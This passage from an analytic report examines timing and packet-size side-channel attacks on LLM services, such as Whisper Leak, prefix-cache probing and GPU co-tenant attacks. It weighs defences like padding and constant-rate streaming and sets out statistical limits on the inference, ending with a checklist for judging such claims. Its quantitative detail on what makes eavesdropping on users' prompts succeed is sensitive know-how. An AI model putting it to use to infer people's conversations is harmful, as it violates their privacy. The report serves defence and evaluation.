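Even with those packets excluded, prompt length can still affect how long the model takes. Pouryousef and colleagues also didn't make the replies equally long, and they acknowledge that their timing data can't separate token generation time from the effects of serving and packaging the tokens. The classifier most often confused programming and mathematics, whose replies had similar timing but quite different lengths. This suggests that the classifier used more than length, but it doesn't connect the timing to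 attention.

### An experiment that would isolate attention

To attribute a topic signal to attention, researchers would have to remove the other causes. They could write several hundred prompts on each of two topics, all exactly 8,000 tokens long, and force the model to output the same 200 tokens after every prompt. This would make the replies identical in length, token sizes and wording.

Speculative decoding would be off, and the other conditions would match the earlier test of attention kernels, including no prefix cache and only one request at a time. A classifier would try to infer the topic of unseen prompts from the time to first token and the 199 gaps between tokens. Comparing runs with dense and sparse attention would show whether the selection of tokens matters. Two further runs would each restore one other possible cause.

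| Run | How the topic could affect timing | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense attention | Small hardware effects | Close to guessing |
| Sparse attention, fixed number of tokens | How scattered the selected tokens are | Slightly better than guessing, if the timing is precise |
| Sparse attention, variable number of tokens | How many tokens the model reads | Better than guessing, if the topics differ in how concentrated attention is |
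| Dense attention, replies of any length | Length of the reply | Better than guessing, if the topics lead to different lengths |
| Dense attention, the model's own replies cut to 200 tokens, with speculation | Number of accepted guesses | Better than guessing, if one topic is more predictable |

If a sparse model leaked the topic, another test could confirm the cause. The researchers would record which token positions the model selects for a medical prompt, then make it read the same positions while it processes a legal prompt, and vice versa. If the classifier then labeled the legal prompt as medical, that would show that the timing depends on the selection. Forcing the wrong selection would normally make the answer worse, but the output is fixed in this test.

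The effect of a fixed-size selection would probably be small, since the 0.1 ms per step estimated from Levy's model adds up to only 20 ms over 200 steps. Researchers with access to the server could detect that, but an eavesdropper would have to distinguish it from network delays and the much larger effects of speculation.

Several studies meet some of these conditions. Carlini and Nasr's test of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 is perhaps the closest to the dense run, because it fixed the number of output tokens and found no difference in average speed. However, the requests differed in difficulty as well as topic, and the researchers could not control the server's load or see how the model worked. Equal averages also don't rule out different patterns of gaps. Chen and colleagues inferred topics from sparse attention, but they used memory accesses on a shared GPU rather than the timing of replies.

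### Hiding the pattern of a reply

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. By the time they published their results in November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced protections. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several never responded. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each streamed message, and Mistral does something similar, according to Microsoft's account of *Whisper Leak*.

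The table shows how well padding, grouping tokens and sending extra packets worked in tests. The first three rows give the area under the precision-recall curve. The other rows give the percentage of questions the attack identified correctly, where guessing gives 2%. REST and LADE are two of the speculative decoding systems that Wei and colleagues tested.

| Defence | Study and target | Before | After | Cost |
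|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | *Whisper Leak*, GPT-4o mini | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
| Five tokens per packet | *Whisper Leak*, GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger pieces |
| Extra packets | *Whisper Leak*, GPT-4o mini | 98.1% | 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |
| Random padding, up to 48 bytes | Wei and colleagues, REST | 100% | 27% | Up to 8.7 times the text data |
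| Tokens from 20 rounds together | Wei and colleagues, REST | 100% | 52% | 20 times the wait between updates |
| Tokens from 20 rounds together | Wei and colleagues, LADE | 65% | 9.2% | 20 times the wait between updates |

These defences worked unusually poorly for GPT-4o mini. For most of the other models that McDonald and Bar Or tested, grouping five tokens removed much of the risk. They also think the padded version of GPT-4o mini is probably no longer a practical target, despite its score of 92.9%. That judgement depends partly on how rarely people discuss the topic, since the rarer it is, the more easily false alarms outnumber correct detections.

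Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes made Wei and colleagues' attack no better than guessing. They put the overhead at 230 times the original data, but this counts only the text, which averages four or five bytes per packet. Real services also send formatting data with each token. Carlini and Nasr found about 150 bytes of it per token in Claude's replies, and Zhang and colleagues found 264 bytes per token group in DeepSeek's. Counting this formatting data, padding would make packets roughly five to eight times larger.

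Many companies build chatbots on another provider's model, and their software can also undo the provider's protection. It may receive grouped or padded text and then send it to the user token by token. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a classifier that used text lengths identified the medical topic 73% of the time from GPT-4o's own interface, but 92% of the time from a chatbot built on it.

Researchers disagree about how well the defenses work. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes grouping and padding as largely effective against existing methods of reconstructing conversations. Zhang and colleagues, however, report recovering about 70% of the information in conversations from several defended services. Their attacker uses more than packet sizes, first collecting many conversations from the same application and then using similar ones as a guide.

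Padding doesn't hide timing. Carlini and Nasr propose sending packets at a constant rate, with empty messages when no token is ready. At one packet every 10 ms, this added almost no delay but increased traffic by 50% to 300%. At one every 80 ms, it increased traffic by less than 10% and delayed each token by 4 to 13 ms. A faster model would need larger packets to avoid longer delays. At 6.8 ms per token, for example, a packet sent every 80 ms would have to hold about 12 tokens.

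Sending packets at a constant rate hides the gaps between tokens, whether speculation or attention causes them, as long as the schedule never depends on the text. The packets must also be the same size, or their lengths will still reveal information. Even then, the eavesdropper can see when the reply ends unless the service keeps sending empty packets for a fixed time.

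## How far do noise, batching and rare targets limit the inference?

Attacks succeed far more often when the attacker can time the same secret repeatedly or choose from a short list of candidates. Without either advantage, the attacker can learn little about an unfamiliar request.

### What one measurement can carry

Suppose an observer measures a delay of up to one second to the nearest millisecond. There are 1,000 possible readings, so one reading carries at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). A prompt of only ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can contain up to 150 bits.

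Ten bits of timing information distinguish about 1,000 readings, and each reading leads to one best guess. If N prompts are equally likely, the observer therefore picks the right one with a probability of at most about 1,000/N. This bound doesn't limit an observer choosing among the 50 medical questions in Wei and colleagues' list, but it rules out reconstructing an unknown prompt word for word, so the observer can only sort unknown prompts into groups.

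Noise reduces the information a timing reading can carry. If the true delays are spread evenly over one second and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 ms, a reading carries about 3.6 bits. Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026) calculate in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* that if a measurement carries 0.1 bits about which of two equally likely topics is present, no classifier using it can be right more than about 68% of the time.

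### Prompts that take the same time

Even a perfect clock can't separate two prompts with the same running time. Tizpaz-Niari, Černý and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Detection and Quantification of Timing Leaks with Neural Networks*, measure the leak by grouping secrets that take the same time. If there are B equally likely secrets and group i contains Bᵢ of them, then

bits leaked = log₂ B − (1/B) Σ Bᵢ log₂ Bᵢ

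A low average leak can hide a serious leak for a few users. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely prompts. If they fall into four groups of 256, each with its own running time, the time leaks 10 − 8 = 2 bits. If instead 1,008 prompts take the same time and the other 16 each have a time of their own, the average leak is only 0.18 bits, but the running time fully identifies any of those 16 prompts.

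Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues applied the formula to SnapBuddy, a Java application. They trained a neural network to predict its running time, limiting the network's information about the secret inputs to a few yes-or-no signals. Six signals were enough. They could distinguish up to 64 groups of secret inputs, but some groups can be empty and the others can differ in size. The leak was 3.0 bits, the same as eight groups of equal size would give.

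With a language model, one delay can also have several causes. According to Ramani and Tantawi's figures, an extra 30 ms could mean 1,500 more prompt tokens, a cache miss on 1,500 tokens, or a short wait in the queue. The observer needs other evidence to tell these apart, such as the size of the encrypted request, because a more precise clock doesn't help.

### How many measurements an attack needs

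Suppose the average delay takes one of two known values, depending on the secret, and the values differ by Δ. Each measurement adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ, so the average of n measurements has noise of σ/√n. The observer chooses whichever value is closer to the average. For an error rate of 2%, half of Δ must be about 2.05 times the remaining noise, which gives

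n ≈ (4.1σ/Δ)²

Detecting a difference of 1 ms under 20 ms of noise therefore takes about 6,700 measurements. The table applies the formula to the timing differences in the earlier worked examples.

| What differs | Δ | 5 ms of noise | 20 ms of noise | 100 ms of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more prompt token | 0.02 ms | 1 million | 17 million | 420 million |
| Attention 4% slower, 5,800 tokens | 0.9 ms | 520 | 8,300 | 210,000 |
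| One percentage point more skipped blocks, 65,536 tokens | 12 ms | 3 | 47 | 1,200 |
| Cache hit on 1,500 tokens | 30 ms | 1 | 8 | 190 |
| 12,000 more prompt tokens | 240 ms | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A passive observer of a single request can measure its time to first token only once. If the two possibilities they are trying to tell apart differ by 1 ms and the noise is 20 ms, they would guess correctly 51% of the time.

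Measurement errors are also rarely independent. Requests sent close together wait in the same queue and share the GPU with the same other jobs. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, then n measurements are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.01, the 6,700 measurements are equivalent to about 99, and taking more could not raise that number above 100. An attacker can cancel much of the shared error by alternating each probe with a reference request, as Song, Pang and colleagues did in their attack on prefix caches.

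### Rare targets

When targets are rare, most of a test's alarms can be false, even if it detects 90% of target requests and raises a false alarm on only 1% of the others. Suppose one request in 10,000 is a target. Among a million requests, the test flags 90 of the 100 targets and 9,999 of the other 999,900 requests, so less than 1% of its alarms are correct. If 46% of the requests were targets, as in *Whisper Leak*'s data, almost 99% of the alarms would be correct.

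With one target in 10,000, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the alarms to be right. Confirming such a low rate takes a lot of data. Even a test with no false alarms on 11,716 unrelated questions, the number that *Whisper Leak* collected, would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.026%. At that upper limit, there would still be nearly three false alarms for every correct one.

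A weak alarm may still be useful to someone who can investigate further, because a flagged request is about 89 times as likely as an average one to be about the target topic. Repeated alarms give stronger evidence. Suppose one user in 10,000 discusses the topic in every request, and the test's errors are independent. If two out of two requests from a user are flagged, the chance that the user is one of these people rises to 45%, and if three out of three are flagged, it rises to 99%. But the errors won't be independent if a user's ordinary questions resemble the target topic.

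### Queues

Queueing can make identical amounts of work take very different times. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving Engines* describes tests in which every prompt had 4,096 tokens and shared 90% of them with the others. On a lightly loaded vLLM server, the median time to first token was 0.52 seconds, but one request in twenty took more than 12.5 seconds. Some requests had arrived while the server was processing another prompt.

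Near full capacity, the delay mainly reflects how long the server has been falling behind. If a server handles 4.4% fewer requests than arrive, its queue keeps growing. A request that arrives halfway through a ten-minute run waits about

(0.044 / 0.956) × 300 seconds ≈ 14 seconds

The measured median was 13.9 seconds. Chance also has a large effect under such load. Three runs that differed only in the random seed for the simulated traffic had median times to first token of 3.0, 3.3 and 10.1 seconds.

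Decode speed was much steadier, with medians that typically varied by about 2% between repeated runs. An observer of a busy service might therefore get cleaner data from the gaps between tokens, although these depend much less on prompt length.

Subtracting the queueing time wouldn't remove all the noise. In tests from *Late but Valuable* (2026), higher load raised the average queueing time from 0.1 to 5.8 seconds. The time from scheduling to the first token also rose, from 1.3 to 2.3 seconds.

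### Batching and chunked prefill

With continuous batching, the server can change the batch before every pass through the network, so a short request can join or leave without waiting for a long one to finish. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* tested how well this shields users from one another on a vLLM server with a batch size of 16. Even when 50% to 75% of the requests came from an attacker who forced very long answers, other users' time to first token rose by only about 3% to 5.7%.

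The paper also derives a limit on how much a slow request delays another user's first token. If the server has enough free memory and isn't overloaded, the average delay is at most the slow request's prefill time divided by the batch size. For a 1,000-token prompt with a prefill time of 26.8 ms in a batch of 16, the limit is about 1.7 ms, however long the answer. A client can therefore learn very little about the length of another user's answer from when their own first token arrives.

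The shielding has two main exceptions. First, decode reads every active request's cache, which lengthened the gaps between tokens by about 5 ms, or 7%. But one long conversation and many short ones can lengthen the gaps equally. Second, when the cache is full, the server stops admitting requests or interrupts some that are already running. When the researchers deliberately filled the memory, the average time to first token for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.15 to 11.05 seconds.

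Chunked prefill also makes a prompt's running time depend on other users' requests. In each pass, the server first reserves space for one token from every request in decode, then fills the rest with part of a waiting prompt. Suppose a pass can hold 2,048 tokens. A prompt of exactly that length needs one pass on an idle server, but two if 20 other users are receiving answers. By Ramani and Tantawi's figures, the second pass adds a fixed 6.7 ms, the same as about 330 extra prompt tokens would add.

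Chunking also spreads out the delay that neighbours see in their answers. An 8,192-token prompt causes at least four slower steps instead of one long freeze. Neighbours may still be able to estimate the prompt's length by counting the slow steps, but other prompts can fill the same passes and distort the count.

But chunking can also reduce noise, because new requests no longer have to wait for another request's entire prefill. In the lightly loaded vLLM test, it lowered the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median from 24 to 6.6.

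### Variation on commercial services

A client of a commercial service sees all these effects together. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists input length, output length, queueing, batching and network delay as influences on total response time. Bian, Yan and colleagues called several models once an hour for five days in July 2025 to measure how much response time varies when the input and output stay the same (*What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, 2025).

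Responses from Llama-3.1-405B, hosted by Together AI, took between 6.5 and 450 seconds. On one day, this model was faster than the smaller Llama-3.1-70B. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 135% for Llama-3.1-70B, 37% for GPT-4o and 3.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. An attack that fails on one service may therefore work on another.

Customers can also reduce noise by paying for OpenAI's priority tier. In a separate three-day test, it reduced GPT-4o's average response time from 9.39 to 5.08 seconds and the coefficient of variation from 26% to 16%, so the standard deviation fell from about 2.4 to 0.8 seconds. By the earlier formula, finding a 30 ms difference in total response time would take roughly 112,000 requests on the standard tier and 12,000 on the priority tier. A real attacker might need fewer, because the time to first token excludes variation in decode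 and because medians are less sensitive than averages to a few very slow responses.

Differences between machines also limit the inference, because an attacker often has to train on one system and attack another. Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained their method for identifying the victim's model on one cloud provider's GH200. Its accuracy fell from about 94% to 72% when they tested it on another provider's GH200, which had a different driver version.

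In live tests, *Isonomy* (2026) found that lengthening a request delayed that request but had no detectable effect on other people's. On Anthropic's service, adding 131,000 tokens to one request delayed it by about 1.4 seconds in the largest experiment. Requests from another workspace, which acted as listeners, shifted by 2.2 ms, with an uncertainty range of −1.9 to 5.5 ms. On OpenAI's service, 16,000 extra tokens delayed the longer request by about 40 ms and the listeners by 1.9 ms, which is again consistent with no effect on the listeners.

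The listeners may have run on different machines from the longer request, so these results don't show that requests sharing a machine are safe. *Isonomy* notes that a published attack placed its listeners on the right copy of the model and had a quiet queue and timing precise enough to distinguish single steps.

### Where noise protects little

Gu and colleagues' audit of prompt caching showed that averaging repeated timings works on real services, despite network delays and other customers' traffic. The secret must stay the same while the attacker repeats the test, as a cached document may for hours.

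Some attacks use the order of replies instead of precise times. Yan and Zhang describe one called OptiLeak, which sends a batch of guesses together and looks at the order in which the replies return. SGLang normally serves the waiting request with the longest cached beginning first. A busy server delays all the guesses, but the correct one can still move ahead of the others, so the queue helps the attacker. According to *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, SGLang returns to serving requests in order of arrival when more than 128 are waiting, which should weaken the signal under very heavy load.

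A single answer also provides many gaps between tokens. In an answer of 200 tokens, 1,000 extra prompt tokens add about 0.055 ms to each gap, or 11 ms between the first token and the last. Network delays to the packets in between don't affect this total, so the only errors are those in the first and last arrival times. If each of these has 5 ms of independent noise, seven such answers would be enough for a 2% error rate. The total can still be measured when tokens are sent in groups, although the individual gaps are hidden. On a shared server, however, one more ordinary request in the batch adds about 0.18 ms to every gap, more than three times the effect of the 1,000 extra prompt tokens.

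A co-tenant avoids network noise but needs access to the victim's hardware and often other favourable conditions. Nazaraliyev and colleagues' length estimate assumes a batch size of 1, and Chen and colleagues' attack on sparse attention requires an unpartitioned GPU and a known system prompt. Local signals can be unreliable too. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used delays in data transfer to send about 8,100 bits per second between two cooperating programs, but only about half the runs succeeded.

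They also suggest using hardware counters instead of a clock. On the GH200, these counters record how often a program accesses parts of main memory, and programs in different partitions share the counters. A spy could use one to estimate the victim's number of accesses to within 5%.

Long prompts can produce signals much larger than the noise. In *Isonomy*'s tests on Anthropic's service, response times within a burst typically varied by 100 to 190 ms, while 131,000 extra tokens added more than a second. A single measurement would usually detect a difference that large.

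### Must an efficient system leak?

Liu and colleagues argue that some leakage is unavoidable in encrypted communication. Their theorem concerns network traffic in general and doesn't mention language models. It compares two kinds of activity, such as visits to two websites, using a statistic such as the number of bytes sent in ten seconds. If the conditions below hold and the two activities are equally likely, the observed traffic carries at least

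I ≥ (1 / (2 ln 2)) · (ρ(D − 2LC) / 2)²

bits about which one took place. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The average value of the statistic differs by at least D between the two activities before encryption.
- Encryption and transmission distort the traffic by no more than C on average.
- A small change in the traffic causes only a small change in the statistic, with L as the maximum ratio.
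- The observer's measurements preserve at least a fraction ρ of the difference that remains, where ρ is greater than zero.
- The distortion is small enough that C is less than D/(2L).

Efficiency matters because padding and delays increase C but use extra bandwidth and time. In Liu and colleagues' example, ρ = 0.8, D = 1 and LC = 0.2, so the bound is about 0.04 bits and the best classifier is right at least 62% of the time. If an attacker could observe independent sessions of the same activity, about 109 would be enough to reduce the error rate to 2%.

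The word "inevitability" overstates what the theorem proves. Limits on overhead keep C finite, but the theorem guarantees a leak only if C is below a particular value. In the example, if LC rises to 0.5, the bound is zero and that guarantee is lost. Whether a service can tolerate that much padding or delay is a practical question. Liu and colleagues also state that the information from repeated sessions grows in exact proportion to their number. This can't be right for a choice between two activities, because the whole secret contains only one bit.

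The theorem doesn't show that attention must leak through running time, either. If two prompts cause the same work and memory accesses, D may be zero for every timing statistic. The system could still leak which prompt it received through packet sizes.

Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage*, offer a way to separate these sources:

total leak = leak from size + extra leak from direction + extra leak from timing

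Each extra term, such as packet direction or timing, counts only the information that earlier terms haven't revealed. In a test on visits to 95 websites through Tor, an anonymity network that sends data in units of equal size, packet size revealed almost nothing and direction added 0.637 bits. A defence that inserts dummy packets reduced the direction term by 63%, but timing still added 0.021 bits. A similar calculation for streamed answers would show how much timing adds for someone who can already see packet sizes.

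### A checklist for claimed attacks

These questions help in judging a claim that timing reveals something about a prompt:

- Who takes the measurements, and can they also see packet sizes or memory accesses? If so, how well does timing work alone?
- How many possible answers does the attacker choose from, and how often would guessing succeed?
- How many times does the attacker measure the same secret? Yan and Zhang report success within a fixed number of queries, with confidence intervals, which makes attacks easier to compare.
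- Were other users active, and did the server use its normal batching, chunking and caching?
- Did the attacker practise on the victim's own machine, or did the method also work on a different one?
- Were the test prompts new in wording and structure, or only new copies of familiar templates?
- What is the false alarm rate, and how many alarms would be right if the target were as rare as it is in real traffic?
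- Do the results include failed runs and requests that the attacker couldn't separate from others?
- If the claim concerns attention, did the prompts and answers have equal lengths, and did the signal disappear when the researchers removed the suspected mechanism?
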